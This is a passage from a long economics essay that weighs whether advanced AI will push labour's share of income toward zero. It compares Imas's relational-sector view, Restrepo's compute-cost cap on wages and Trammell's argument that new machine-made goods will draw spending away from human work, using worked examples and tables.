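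The income effect also gets weaker as countries get richer, which matters because Imas limits his claim to rich countries. If a household's total spending rises by 10%, its spending on each thing it buys must rise by 10% on average, so the elasticities, weighted by spending, average 1. As services fill the budget, their elasticity must fall towards 1. Comin and colleagues put it at 1.29 for Tanzania in 2000 and at 1.04 for the Netherlands. At 1.04, if the Dutch became twice as rich and prices stayed the same, services would go from 70% of their spending to 72%. For rising incomes to have a larger effect, they would have to move money within services, for example from streaming subscriptions to tutors. Comin and colleagues do find large differences in income elasticity within services, but the result that Imas quotes treats services as a single category.

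Prices might have a larger effect, but whether they raise or lower the share of spending on human services depends on σ, the elasticity of substitution. Suppose a household divides its spending equally between human services and everything else, and human services then become ten times as expensive relative to the rest. The table leaves out any income effect.

| Elasticity of substitution (σ) | Share of spending on human services afterwards |
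|---|---|
| 0 | 91% |
| 0.5 | 76% |
| 1 | 50% |
| 3 | 1% |

The estimates of σ for the 39 countries together are 0.50 and 0.57, which would leave about three quarters of spending with human services. But these estimates measure how readily buyers switched between services and goods, such as haircuts and shirts. The elasticity between a human tutor and a machine tutor could easily be above 1. In that case, cheaper machines would draw spending away from human tutors, and only a strong income effect could bring it back.

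### Why this demand might never be satisfied

Imas also has to explain why demand for human work would not level off as demand for cloth did. His explanation is that people compare themselves with others. The French thinker René Girard held that people often want a thing because others want it, and Imas adds that they want it more when others can't have it. Rousseau distinguished the instinct for self-preservation, which food and shelter can satisfy, from the need to be seen as superior. Food and shelter cannot satisfy the second need, since nobody's standing rises if everyone's house doubles in size.

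One of his examples, borrowed from the critic Dave Hickey, is an Armani suit. People don't buy one because it keeps them warmer, and a machine could copy its look, but the most expensive suits still involve a lot of handwork because that is part of what buyers want. In experiments by Imas and his colleagues, people offered more for an identical product when they learned that others couldn't buy it, and this exclusivity raised the value of human-made art more than that of AI-made art.

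The argument is much older than AI. Thorstein Veblen, in *The Theory of the Leisure Class* (1899), described the accumulation of wealth as a race for reputation that no general increase in wealth could end. Fred Hirsch, in *Social Limits to Growth* (1976), argued that as ordinary goods become plentiful, people compete harder for things whose supply cannot grow. If both were right, very capable machines would make human time a mark of status. Once a machine can make a perfect handbag for next to nothing, carrying one is little evidence of the owner's rank. People who still want to display rank need something scarce, and human time is scarce because nobody has more than 24 hours a day. They might then pay for hand stitching because it took hours of somebody's time, even if the machine's stitching was better.

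Human time would compete, though, with other scarce things that show rank at least as well, such as beachfront land and old paintings. Imas accepts that land, energy and compute (computing capacity for running AI systems) may absorb a great deal of income. Status spending also tends to favour a few people over the rest. Diners compete for a table at a famous chef's restaurant, but very few compete to be served by an ordinary waiter, whose hours are just as limited.

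A bigger weakness is that the argument about status doesn't fit most of the jobs listed. Exclusivity may explain why people pay more for a one-off print or a tailored suit, but patients don't value a nurse because other patients have to go without one. Talking to Patel, Imas gave a different reason, an intrinsic preference for empathy, connection and dealing with another person. That suits nursing and teaching much better, but it's not obviously insatiable, since a patient may want one kind nurse and have no use for three. Most of the 50 million jobs therefore depend on a preference that might be satisfied, rather than on the desire for exclusivity, which might never be.

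Tastes could also change as people get used to machine therapists and come to prefer them. Imas tentatively suggests that evolution would work against this, because people who want human company are more likely to find a partner and have children than people who are content with an AI. Patel replied that this depends on how people reproduce in future. Even if Imas is right, such selection takes generations, which is much too slow to protect jobs in the next few decades.

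### What it would take for demand for labour to reach zero

Albrecht defends a more modest version of the view by disputing a popular comparison, which holds that if AI can do what people do, people will become obsolete as horses did. The United States had 4.3 million horses in 1840 and 27.3 million in 1920, but by 1960 tractors had helped to reduce the number of horses and mules on its farms to about 3 million. Albrecht replies that horses basically had one job. When a machine makes one kind of human work cheaper, customers spend the savings on something else, which may involve human work.

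He asks what it would mean for demand for human labour to reach zero. Part of the price of a cup of coffee goes to the barista, the roaster, the lorry driver, the farmer and the people who built the lorry. Using a method that Wassily Leontief developed, economists can trace any purchase back through its suppliers and add up all the pay included in its price. The labour share is the average fraction of a product's price that ends up as somebody's pay, weighted by each product's share of total spending. It is zero only if none of that spending goes to a person for work at any stage of production.

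Albrecht then supposes that AI removes nearly all human labour from 85% of the economy, including software, law, medicine and most management. The other 15% of spending goes on things such as elder care, surgery, teaching in person, skilled trades and live performance, and at least 30% of that money ends up as pay. The labour share is then at least

0.15 × 0.30 = 0.045, or 4.5%.

He calls this the "absolute lowest possible bound", which is too strong because it holds only if his two inputs are right, and he offers no estimate to support either. For the 15%, he assumes that buyers will keep spending on human services whatever machines offer, which is what the two sides disagree about. If they spent 1%, the bound would fall to 0.3%. The 30% depends on people still doing a good part of the work in those services. A care home where robots did the lifting, cooking and cleaning might pay much less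 in wages.

The 15% also has to be a share of all spending, including investment. Suppose the owners of machines put most of their income into building more of them, so that household consumption is only a fifth of all spending. Even if households spent 15% of their budgets on human services, and 30% of that went to workers, this would add only 0.9 percentage points to the labour share. Patel raised a similar worry with Imas. People buy from machines, but machines don't buy coffee from human baristas, so money seems to leave the human economy. It could return, because the machines' earnings go to their owners, who can spend them on human work. But Patel pointed out that the richest people leave most of their wealth invested, and most of that investment might one day need no workers.

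Workers could be well off or badly off with a labour share of 4.5%, depending partly on how much total income had grown. If the American share fell to that level from 52.8% in mid-2026, total income would have to grow nearly twelvefold to keep total pay the same.

The historical evidence supports the view better than the bound does. Albrecht notes that Americans spent most of their consumption budget on physical goods in 1929 and now spend about two thirds of it on services, where a larger share of each dollar goes to employees. He also notes that labour's share is 67% in the industries that buy the most software and 55% in those that buy the least, so decades of cheap software have not driven people out of the industries that use it most. This is much weaker evidence about software that could do jobs by itself than about software that helped people do them.

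### How much Imas is claiming

Imas claims that spending and employment in rich countries will move towards the relational sector, and that this sector will remain a substantial part of the economy, though he doesn't say how large "substantial" is. He therefore thinks that workers' share of national income may well shrink but will not fall to zero. The economist Philip Trammell thinks it will probably shrink towards nothing, because he expects new machine-made goods to draw spending away from the relational sector.

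Over two centuries, machine-made shirts and chairs replaced handmade ones, which might look like evidence against Imas. He answers that most households were too poor to choose otherwise, because the machine-made shirt met the same need for a fraction of the price. He thinks a fair test would come only when basic goods are so cheap that most people no longer need to economise on them. That answer is reasonable, but it also makes his view hard to disprove with anything that has happened so far.

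He was more cautious in the interview with Patel. He said the relational sector could explain a high labour share, but he declined to forecast one. His example was a doctor, who fills in insurance forms, phones drug companies and talks to patients. Machines might do everything except deliver the diagnosis and support the patient. If patients would pay more for a person to do that part, the job belongs to the relational sector. Researchers could find out by asking people what they would pay for a service produced entirely by machines, and for the same service with one task left to a human. Imas said that economists don't have this data, and that his scenario fails if replacing the human lowers the product's value too little, or does so in too few jobs.

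By this test, the count of nearly 50 million relational jobs is too high, since people in those jobs spend much of their time on paperwork and other tasks that customers would happily leave to a machine. By Bessen's rule, if the part of the visit that needs a doctor takes ten minutes instead of thirty, and the number of visits barely grows, there will be fewer doctors, however much patients value those ten minutes. Imas expects the job to change instead, with emotional support and attention becoming the core of what Lichtenberg describes as the doctor's or teacher's work. For that to keep as many doctors employed, patients would have to want longer conversations, and someone would have to pay for them.

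The argument also depends on buyers having money. Cheaper commodities help workers who still have jobs, but those who have lost theirs to machines may be unable to afford a tutor. Imas had earlier worked through a scenario in which the owners of machines already have all they want, displaced workers have nothing to spend, and the economy shrinks. He now thinks this is less likely, because owners who compare themselves with one another would keep finding human services to buy, but he accepts that owners' time is limited. If all the gains went to 1% of adults, and only they could afford to hire anyone, each would have to employ 99 people to keep everyone else in work. In the interview with Patel, he discussed a negative income tax and giving everyone shares in companies, though he said that his and Trammell's models leave out politics.

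Imas told Lichtenberg that the pace of change could also decide whether the outcome is hopeful or worrying, because people need time to retrain and move into relational work. He thinks his framework fits developing countries much less well. Many of them earn their income by making commodities for rich countries, and if machines in rich countries took over that production, these countries could lose the income before their own households were rich enough to pay for human services.

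## The view that machine costs will cap what human work can earn

Imas's forecast depends on buyers wanting a person even when a machine offers the same service for much less. Pascual Restrepo, in *We Won't be Missed* (2025), assumes instead that, with enough computing power, a machine can make up for anything a person brings to a job, including warmth. He concludes that if computing capacity also kept growing, people would still have work and would together earn more than before, but nobody could earn more than it would cost to replace them with compute. Because the rest of the economy would go on growing, wages would shrink toward zero as a share of national income.

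### What Restrepo assumes

His first premise is that the economy develops artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defines as knowing how to turn compute into every kind of work that people now do. For each kind of work, some finite amount of compute would replace an hour of a person's effort. That amount may be huge, so with AGI it is possible to automate everything but not necessarily worthwhile. For physical work, computers control machines, and he counts the energy they use as compute. His second premise is that compute is limited at any moment but grows without end.

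In symbols, the amount done of any kind of work, such as baking, is

X = L + Q ÷ α,

where L is the hours people spend on it, Q is the compute firms use for it, and α is the compute that replaces one hour. If α is 5, then 20 hours from bakers and 50 units of compute give 30 hours' worth of baking. The plus sign means that buyers don't care who did the baking, so σ between the baker and the machine is infinite. Total output depends on the amounts of all the kinds of work together, and doubling every one of them doubles output, which economists call constant returns to scale.

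Restrepo then divides work into bottleneck and supplementary work. Work is a bottleneck if the economy can keep growing only if the quantity or value of that work rises without limit. His examples include feeding and sheltering people, producing energy, advancing science, delivering goods and defending the country. Work is supplementary if the economy can keep growing while both its quantity and value stay within bounds. He suggests arts and crafts, literature, hospitality, design, customer support, the work of judges and perhaps his own profession, academic economics. The examples are only illustrative, and he expects the boundary to move with people's preferences.

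The word "bottleneck" confused some economists who heard the paper at a conference, because they took it to mean a step in production that AI cannot yet do. Benzell and Fradkin try to define it in *Will Super-Intelligence's Opportunity Costs Save Human Labor?*, an episode of their economics podcast. Seth Benzell takes work to be a bottleneck when its elasticity of substitution with other work is 1 or less. Restrepo's definition is wider. If that elasticity were constant at 3, a thousandfold increase in everything else would make a fixed amount of human work ten times as expensive, and its price would keep rising as everything else grew, so the work would still be a bottleneck by his definition. Work is supplementary only if there is a price above which buyers would never pay for it, however rich they became. Hotels and customer support may meet that condition, but it is a demanding one.

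### Bread and wine

A small economy with invented numbers shows how Restrepo's results follow. It uses the same two goods as his slides for *We Won't Be Missed*. Each of its 100 people can make one loaf or one bottle of wine a day, and they always want one loaf with each bottle, which together make a meal. Without machines, 50 people bake and 50 make wine, so they produce 50 meals a day and each person earns half a meal.

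Suppose AGI then arrives, with 600 units of compute available. One unit replaces a day of baking, and four units replace a day of winemaking. All 100 people move to wine because each saves the most compute there. The owners of compute use 200 units to bake 200 loaves and the other 400 to make 100 more bottles. The economy now produces 200 meals a day.

An extra meal takes five units of compute, one for the loaf of bread and four for the bottle of wine, so a unit of compute is worth a fifth of a meal. A winemaker does the work of four units, and so earns four fifths of a meal. No employer would pay more, because four units of compute would do the job for less. This is the textbook cap on pay when a machine is a perfect substitute for a worker. Pay doesn't fall to zero, because compute that is making wine can't bake bread at the same time.

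| Units of compute | Meals a day | Total pay, in meals | Labour share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 50 | 100% |
| 600 | 200 | 80 | 40% |
| 39,600 | 8,000 | 80 | 1% |

The general formula for output, once firms have automated all bottleneck work, is

Y = A × (Q + H),

where A is the output that one more unit of compute adds, Q is the total amount of compute, and H is the compute it would take to replace everyone, with each person counted at the task that would take the most compute. In the example, 1/5 × (600 + 400) = 200 meals. A worker's wage is A times the compute that would replace that worker. Before AGI, the economy needed both people and machines, so extra machines made each worker more valuable. In this formula people and compute simply add together, and more compute raises output without raising anyone's pay.

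Firms automate all bottleneck work because leaving any of it to people would become too expensive. If compute only baked bread and people made all the wine, the limited supply of wine would hold the economy to 100 meals a day. As loaves piled up, each bottle would become more valuable, and the owners of compute could earn more by switching some of it to wine. Likewise, any bottleneck becomes more valuable as the rest of the economy grows, until doing the work with compute is cheaper than going without.

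Supplementary work can stay with people indefinitely. Suppose the economy has ten more people, who can only sing. Listeners will never pay more than 0.6 meals for a day of singing, and replacing a singer would take five units of compute, which are worth a whole meal. Nobody would use compute for that, so the singers keep their jobs however much compute there is. If their pay ever rose above one meal, though, compute would replace them, so supplementary work left to people always pays less than the cap. Restrepo thinks much of today's work might be like this, with compute going to uses such as fusion energy or defence against asteroids while hospitality and live performance carry on much as they are. Those jobs would be stable, but in this version of the model their pay would not keep rising.

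### Why comparative advantage does not save the labour share

David Ricardo's principle of comparative advantage seems to offer workers more than this. It holds that two trading partners both gain if each concentrates on what it gives up least to produce, even if one of them is better at everything. Noah Smith applies it to AI in *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, a post on his economics blog Noahpinion. Suppose a gigaflop of compute (a billion operations a second) could produce $1,000 of value by doing a one-hour medical appointment, where a human doctor would produce $200. If the same gigaflop could produce $2,000 of value by doing electrical engineering, it should be used for that, and the doctor should do the appointment. Smith argues that people could therefore keep well-paid jobs even if AI were better at all of them.

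Smith is right that there would still be work. Everyone in the bread-and-wine economy has a job in which they have a comparative advantage. Their share of income still falls to 1%, because comparative advantage determines who does which job but not how much it pays. People would be in the position of a small country that trades with a huge one and has to accept its prices.

The doctor's pay also depends on compute staying expensive. With one gigaflop, the AI produces five times as much value in the appointment as the doctor, so it could match the doctor with a fifth of a gigaflop. When a gigaflop is worth $2,000, that fifth costs $400, and the doctor is cheaper at $200. If compute becomes plentiful and a gigaflop is worth only $500, the same fifth costs $100, and the doctor has to accept $100 or lose the work.

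Smith answers that a richer society would spend more on AI's best uses, so the price of compute would rise without limit. In Restrepo's basic model, the price falls to a constant because each addition to compute goes to less valuable uses. But his paper also has a version in which AI does scientific research, and it partly supports Smith. Technology keeps improving there, so each unit of compute produces more. Restrepo doesn't discuss wages in that version, but his equations imply that they grow at the growth rate of compute divided by β, a measure of how quickly new ideas become harder to find. If compute grows by 10% a year and β is 2, wages grow by 5% a year and output by 15%. Pay would then rise indefinitely, but labour's share of output would still shrink by about a tenth each year.

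### How much compute it would take

Labour's share of income in the basic model is at most H ÷ (Q + H). Restrepo cites estimates that a human brain performs between 10^16 and 10^18 operations a second. If replacing a person took 10^16, replacing all 8 billion people would take 8 × 10^25 (H). Once compute (Q) reached 10^28, labour's share would be at most about 0.8%. Restrepo puts today's total compute at about 10^21, which is 80,000 times less than H, so the formula currently sets no real limit on the labour share.

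The press has sometimes misreported these numbers. Lichtenberg (2026), in *A Yale economist says AGI won't automate most jobs*, gives 10^18 as the computing power of all human brains combined, but that is the upper estimate for one brain. If his figure were right, labour's share would already be capped at 0.1%.

Restrepo's figure for today is based on an estimate for early 2023 and is now out of date. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* puts the combined capacity of all AI chips sold so far at more than that of 15 million Nvidia H100s. An H100 performs roughly 10^15 operations a second at the precision AI software commonly uses, so the total is about 1.5 × 10^22. From there, compute would reach 10^28 in about 19 years if it doubled every year, or in about 52 years at the pace of 1980 to 2007, when it grew a thousandfold.

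The estimate of the brain's speed matters just as much. At 10^18 operations a second per person, labour's share could still be as high as 44% when compute reached 10^28. The cap on an individual's pay also depends on this estimate. If an H100 rented for $2 an hour, matching 10^16 operations a second would take ten of them and cost $20 an hour, while matching 10^18 would cost $2,000. The brain's speed also doesn't determine how much compute a program needs to do a person's job, which could be far more or far less. Restrepo's theory gives much stronger support for the existence of a cap than for any particular level.

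Benzell is more than 90% confident that labour's share of income will fall very far within a century of AGI, perhaps to between 5% and 20%, but he puts the chance of it falling below 1% at less than 10%. Most income would go to the owners of compute. Restrepo suggests either paying everyone a universal income or treating compute as a public resource, like land, and sharing the income from it. He also describes another loss, which his title refers to: if half of us stopped working today, the economy would collapse, whereas in the world he describes hardly anyone would notice.

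### How pay would change along the way

The bread-and-wine example jumps straight to the end. On the way there, pay depends on whether compute or software is holding automation back.

If the software exists and compute is scarce, firms first automate the tasks that need the least compute. Workers leave each task gradually, and as they do, their pay falls along with the price of compute. Once they have all left, their pay rises again, because the work they have moved to becomes more valuable as everything else expands. This repeats until workers have only the task that needs the most compute left to do. Their pay then climbs until it equals the cost of doing that task with compute, and stays tied to that cost. Total wages rise throughout.

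If compute is plentiful but software is missing, pay can change suddenly. Suppose the bread-and-wine economy has its 600 units of compute but nobody has yet written software that can make wine. Compute bakes more bread than anyone wants, and all 100 people make wine. Bread is free because there is compute to spare, so a bottle of wine is worth a whole meal, and so is a day's pay. When the winemaking software arrives, output doubles from 100 meals to 200, but pay drops by a fifth, to 0.8 of a meal. Restrepo proves that automating the last task a group of workers can do always lowers their pay in this kind of transition, because until then they earned extra for being the only ones who could do it.

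Lichtenberg thinks the sudden kind resembles the present, and compares the extra pay for workers who can't yet be automated with the pay of construction workers on data centres, who earn about $81,800 a year on average, roughly 32% more than on other sites. But these construction workers are in demand because companies are rushing to build more compute, which suggests that compute is scarce. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reports that in early 2026 customers found it almost impossible to rent chips at short notice, even after prices rose. Compute may well be the limit in some kinds of work and software in others.

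Restrepo takes the growth of compute as given. Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025), in *Discussion*, the formal reply to his paper, think this assumption hides some of the most important questions. The performance of ordinary processors improved by 52% a year between 1994 and 2003 but by only 4% a year between 2015 and 2018. AI chips have kept improving for longer but face the same physical limits. Without further gains from hardware or algorithms, more compute means proportionally more spending. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* already puts investment in AI at close to $1 trillion a year. Thompson and colleagues think compute could even stop growing, because firms would not pay for more of it while people were cheaper. The labour share would then stop falling while still well above zero. They also cite a study of tasks that computer vision can already do, which found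 that people would remain cheaper for decades even if the cost of automation halved every year.

### Whether total pay could fall

Restrepo also shows that total wages cannot fall below their level before AGI, because people could always go back to working as they did then. Suppose ten people in the bread-and-wine economy set up a zone without AGI and make five meals a day by hand. The rest of the economy would lose the eight meals they had been earning, so the move would make no sense. But if the machine economy paid them only 0.4 meals each, they would gain by leaving, and in a competitive economy people would do so.

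The guarantee covers only total pay, so some workers can lose badly while others gain more. It also compares the future with an economy that has no compute, rather than with today's, so total pay can fall from its current level. When software learned to make wine, total pay fell from 100 meals to 80, which was still above the 50 that people made by hand. Thompson and colleagues likewise doubt that workers would gain from moving from today's partial automation to full automation, and they add that wages have historically fallen when machines took over workers' most expert tasks.

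Autor and Kausik (2026), in *Resolving the automation paradox*, are more hopeful about further automation. They estimate that the decline in the American labour share produced 16% of real wage growth between 1954 and 2019. In their theory, wages peak at a certain labour share, and they find that all twelve industrialised countries they studied are still above it. Below that level, further automation would reduce wages.

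The no-AGI zone also needs materials. Benzell pointed out on the podcast that someone who goes to the woods to live by hand may find that machines have already used the wood. This is an old problem in economic theory. Caselli and Manning (2017), in *Robot Arithmetic*, prove a more general version of Restrepo's result. They show that better technology raises average wages as long as machines become cheaper relative to consumer goods. Their proof assumes constant returns to scale, among other conditions, and they warn that it fails if something other than labour is in fixed supply, such as a rare earth that robots require. The gains could then go to whoever owns that resource.

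In Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, Matthew Barnett models how a fixed supply of land could lower wages. He uses a common formula in which output depends on labour, capital and land, each raised to a power, with the powers adding up to 1. Suppose land's power is 0.1, and AGI lets the economy increase its labour and capital a thousandfold while the amount of land stays the same. Wages then halve unless technology doubles productivity. He expects innovation to offset the fall in wages for many years, but not indefinitely, because there are physical limits to what technology can do. He puts the chance that wages will fall below what a person needs to live at 1 in 3 within 20 years, and 2 in 3 within 100.

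Restrepo accepts that his argument fails if other resources run short. He replies that AGI would help expand the supply of land and energy, and that the sum of wages and returns to land would still rise. "We own these other factors just as we own labor," he writes. That is true of society as a whole but of little help to a worker who rents a flat and owns no land. Smith, who is far more optimistic about jobs, also thinks that AI could price people out of energy, and he favours legal limits on data centres' energy use. The AI chips sold up to January 2026 already need more than 10 gigawatts of power, about twice what New York City uses, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*.

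### When people have to check the machine

Restrepo's basic equation leaves out the human checking of a machine's work. *AI and the Two Margins of Work* (2026) adds it. A firm uses AI for a task when compute and human checking together cost less than having a person do the task. If compute for an hour's work costs $8 and checking takes 12 minutes, AI is cheaper once the wage passes $10. If checking takes 45 minutes, the wage can rise to $32 before AI is cheaper. If it takes the full hour, the price of compute puts no limit on pay.

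Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) respond to Restrepo's title in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, writing that humans "will indeed be missed". They argue that machine work gets cheaper as the price of compute falls, but verifying it still takes human time, so verification becomes the limit on growth. Restrepo's first premise implies that compute could do this work too. Catalini and colleagues think that using AI to check AI gives false confidence, because both have the same blind spots. If that remained true of much better systems, verification would be a bottleneck that can't be automated, and machine costs would not cap the pay of the people who do it.

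### Whether more compute can replace the human touch

Restrepo treats a therapist's empathy as something that extra compute can make up for. He asks the reader to imagine an AI system that does everything the best therapists do, knows the patient perfectly, never gets tired and is available at any hour, and then asks whether anyone would still insist on a human. He also asks whether parents would keep a sick child from a far better AI doctor because it lacked the human touch. If the answer is no, the human touch only raises α, the compute needed to replace an hour of the work. This makes the work more expensive to automate, but its pay is still capped.

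His examples are persuasive because the patient in them wants to get better. Anyone who wants a result should accept whatever produces more of it, and that may well be compute. But no amount of compute can satisfy someone who wants another person to have listened, because a machine isn't a person. For that kind of demand, α is infinite and the first premise fails. Finding out how many patients have each kind of demand takes evidence that a thought experiment can't supply.

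Thompson and colleagues make the same objection with athletes, since much of what spectators pay for is human struggle and achievement. But they don't think it weakens the theory much, because the economy can grow without automating sport. Compute only has to do some set of tasks that is enough for output to expand forever. Restrepo discusses art and sport in his slides and doubts that anything people value for cultural reasons could be a bottleneck, because it competes with entertainment made by AI and because different cultures value different things. He says, for example, that the American football star Tom Brady would be poor if he were Colombian.

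So workers need more than a job that only a human can do. Benzell gave the example of a Jewish ceremony in which a family pays a member of the priestly line five silver shekels for their firstborn son. By definition, no machine can receive the payment. But the price is fixed, so unless silver became much more valuable, the payment would shrink as a share of family income as the economy grew.

Whether the labour share rises or falls then depends on the elasticity of substitution (σ) between work that only people can do and everything else. As everything else expands, the share of spending that goes to human work grows if σ is below 1, as in Baumol's example of shirts and lessons, and shrinks if σ is above 1.

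Restrepo's model also leaves out the effect of rising incomes on what people buy. It assumes constant returns in consumption as well as production, so at the same prices richer people divide their spending in the same proportions as poorer ones. Thompson and colleagues object that this contradicts the evidence. One of them, Danial Lashkari, is also one of the three economists whose estimates of income effects Imas relies on. But higher incomes would protect pay only in work that compute cannot replace. In other work, the extra demand would go to machines as soon as pay reached the cap.

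Restrepo adds that even if everyone came to regard some form of art as infinitely valuable, it would sustain growing wages only for a select few. That is plausible for footballers and singers, whom millions can watch at once. It is much less plausible for nurses and child-care workers, because each can look after only a few people at a time. If patients and parents insisted on human care, they would need a great many workers.

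## The view that new machine-made goods will draw spending away from human work

Restrepo's cap on pay fails wherever buyers insist on a person. Philip Trammell, head of economics at Epoch AI, accepts that such buyers exist but still expects labour's share of income to fall towards zero. He makes the argument in *Is labor a luxury in the long run?*, an essay published by the research institute Forethought in March 2026. Some goods include human work by their nature, and he calls these human-intrinsic. A robot may play as well as any violinist, for example, but it can't give a concert by human musicians. Trammell thinks machines will keep offering people other things that they would rather buy.

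His claim is about labour's share, and he leaves open whether wages would rise or fall. Ordinary workers would be in nearly the same position whether the share fell to zero, settled below 5%, or went mostly to a few star entertainers.

### Why a mild taste for human work could be enough

Trammell starts with a case in which human work wins. Suppose that a person's satisfaction is

u = 10(1 − e^−K) + (1 − e^−L),

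where K is the amount of machine-made goods that person has and L is the amount of human work. Each part rises towards a ceiling. Machine-made goods can add up to 10 points and human work at most 1, so this person could live well without any human services.

Now suppose the number of machines grows while L stays at 1, because nobody can do more than one person's work. The price of each good is proportional to the satisfaction one more unit would add, which is 10e^−K for machine-made goods and e^−1, or about 0.37, for human work. Spending is price times quantity.

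| Machine-made goods (K) | Value of one more unit | Spending on machine-made goods | Spending on human work | Labour's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.68 | 3.68 | 0.37 | 9% |
| 3 | 0.50 | 1.49 | 0.37 | 20% |
| 5 | 0.067 | 0.34 | 0.37 | 52% |
| 10 | 0.0005 | 0.005 | 0.37 | 99% |

In this example, labour's share rises because machine-made goods become nearly worthless at the margin, not because people come to value human work more. Between K = 5 and K = 10 the quantity of machine-made goods doubles, but an extra unit is worth about 148 times less, so spending on them falls by a factor of about 74. In general, spending on a good falls if doubling its quantity cuts its price by more than half. If there is a limit to how much satisfaction machine-made goods can give, their price must eventually start dropping by more than half each time their quantity doubles.

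Human work is also a luxury here. With K = 5 and an average budget of 1, anyone whose budget is below 0.38 buys only machine-made goods. A person with the average budget spends 52% of it on human work, a person with twice the average spends 68%, and the share approaches five sixths for the very rich. Imas sees the same pattern in the budgets of rich and poor households.

Trammell thinks most economists underrate this possibility because their models have a single "output" that can serve as either machines or consumer goods. In such a model, labour keeps a high share only if people remain necessary for building machines as well as for entertaining one another. Trammell models machines and consumer goods separately, so robots can build robots while consumers still want work done by people. Needing people to build the machines would even slow the rise in labour's share, because machines would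 take longer to become plentiful.

### Other things that stay scarce

For labour to end up with 99% of spending, human work has to be the only scarce thing that people want. Trammell lists several others, including minerals, natural beaches, historical artefacts, cleared flight paths for private jets, goods under patent, and inventions that nobody can yet mass-produce. Any of them might absorb the money that machines save, though neither they nor human-intrinsic work is close to doing so today. Mining makes up 1.2% of American GDP. Arts, entertainment and recreation make up 1.1%, and wages in that sector come to less than 0.6% of GDP.

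Buyers keep spending on other goods because they want more of them than their rivals have. Suppose each side in a lawsuit has bought 100 hours of legal work from machines. Ten more hours raise one side's share of the total from 50% to 52.4%. Once each side has 200 hours, the same gain takes 20, so an extra hour is worth half as much. When the price of an hour halves, both sides therefore buy twice as many, and spending on litigation stays the same however cheap the work gets.

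Spending on actual contests could fall or keep growing. If the evidence decides most legal cases once both sides are well represented, further legal work is useless and spending on it falls. But if the larger army almost always wins, extra weapons never lose their value, and military spending could take a growing share of income indefinitely. Trammell puts cybersecurity and marketing in the same group. His conclusion requires only that one machine-made good of this kind take over spending, though governments can limit some of these contests, as they do with arms treaties.

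Some people may also never have enough of what machines provide. Trammell's main example is a philanthropist who wants as much happiness in the universe as possible and can turn each machine into a happy artificial mind. The thousandth machine is worth as much to this person as the first. Others might always want more years of life.

He also doubts Imas's argument that competition for status might keep demand for human work from ever being satisfied. The rich compete by hiring people, but also by owning sports teams, newspapers and rocket companies, or by having the largest fortune. Once machines can build and run such assets, competition over them creates no jobs.

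### The time that human services take

Human services also take up the buyer's time, as the economist Gary Becker pointed out about consumption in general in 1965. Most human work today goes into things that take no extra time to use. A car built by people, for example, takes no longer to drive than one built by robots. Trammell argues that if the only reason left to hire people is their human touch, customers will have to spend time with them to get any benefit. Each improvement in what machines offer means customers give up more by spending their time that way.

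He adapts the formula to

u = (1 − L) × N(1 − e^−K) + L,

where L is now the fraction of a person's time spent on human services and N is the quality of what machines offer. If machine-made goods are plentiful, an hour spent with them is worth about N and an hour of human service is worth 1. At N = 0.9 this person spends all available time on human services. At N = 1.1 the person spends none, even if the services are free.

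Trammell gives the example of driverless taxis. People who prefer them wouldn't take a human-driven taxi even if it were free, just as few people would go back to riding a horse. He extends the argument to other limits on consumption. A meal cooked by a person uses up appetite, and handmade furniture uses up space in the house.

There is some evidence that time affects what people choose. *Consumer Demand and Market Competition with Time-Intensive Goods* (Goodman, Henry de Frahan and colleagues, 2026) reports two field experiments on demand for Facebook and Instagram. Users responded little to the number of advertisements, the main burden of using the platforms, but the time that activities take significantly influenced what users turned to instead. The study concerns apps, so it supports the general principle but does not show that people would give up human company for better machines.

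The formula exaggerates the effect because it makes every hour of an activity worth as much as the one before. A tiny improvement in machines then moves all of a person's time from one activity to another at once. Most people tire of any activity after enough hours, so they would probably split their time between the two.

The argument is also much weaker for care than for entertainment. A patient who needs washing and turning has to spend time being nursed whether a person or a robot does it. Parents who hire a nanny gain time, and better ways to spend that time make child care more valuable to them. A robot nanny would free up as much time as a human one, so the choice would depend on price, safety and the parents' feelings about who looks after their child. One reader of Trammell's essay objected that the taxi is a poor comparison for services people buy for the human presence.

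### When machines keep offering something new

In the first example, machine-made goods lose their value because people have as much of them as they could want. Trammell thinks inventors will keep this from happening. To show how, he lets the ceiling on what machine-made goods can offer vary:

u = N(1 − e^−K/N) + (1 − e^−L).

N is now that ceiling, and it rises whenever a person or machine invents a good that no quantity of the old goods could replace. Human work is still fixed at 1, so the result depends on whether N grows at least as fast as K.

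| Machine-made goods (K) | Labour's share if N stays at 10 | Labour's share if N grows as fast as K |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9% | 9% |
| 30 | 20% | 3% |
| 50 | 52% | 2% |
| 100 | 99% | 1% |

Labour's share can fall even if N grows more slowly than K. As K rises from 10 to 100, labour's share stays at 9% if N roughly triples, to about 30, and falls if N grows more than that. But over the next tenfold rise in K, N would have to grow almost sixfold to keep labour's share from rising, and nearly tenfold over later ones. In the very long run, then, Trammell's forecast holds only if new goods appear almost as fast as machines multiply.

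Computing provides evidence both for and against this view. In Patel's interview with Trammell and Imas, Patel mentioned research by the economist Chad Jones showing that computing's share of the economy has fallen even as the number of transistors has grown at least a trillionfold. Trammell offered a pessimistic version of Moore's law, in which the value of computation halves every 18 months because people run out of uses for it. AI then provided a new use. According to Patel, an Nvidia H100 chip costs more to rent now than it did three years ago, although much better chips have since appeared. Imas said the ultimate question is how many new uses people find for compute. He accepted that labour's share would go to zero if new machine-made goods arrived fast enough and human services gained no comparable variety.

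People can invent new services too, but in the formula this raises the value of their work only up to a limit. If new human services were endlessly varied but the hours available stayed the same, the value of one more unit of human work would rise from 0.37 to at most 1. With K and N both at 100, labour's share would then be under 3% rather than 1%. Trammell expects this imbalance because human abilities limit what new human services can be, while machines of every possible kind have far fewer limits.

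### Singers in Mongolia and a bottle of Coke

Trammell asks what an economist in Mongolia in the year 1000 might have predicted. The economy produced horses, cheese and yurts, which people could learn to make more efficiently, and songs, which would always take a singer the same time. The first formula implies that people would eventually have all the horses and cheese they wanted and spend nearly all their money on songs. A thousand years later, singers still receive almost none of total spending. People began buying new goods such as cars and smartphones, and almost anyone would prefer a first car to another doubling of their horses.

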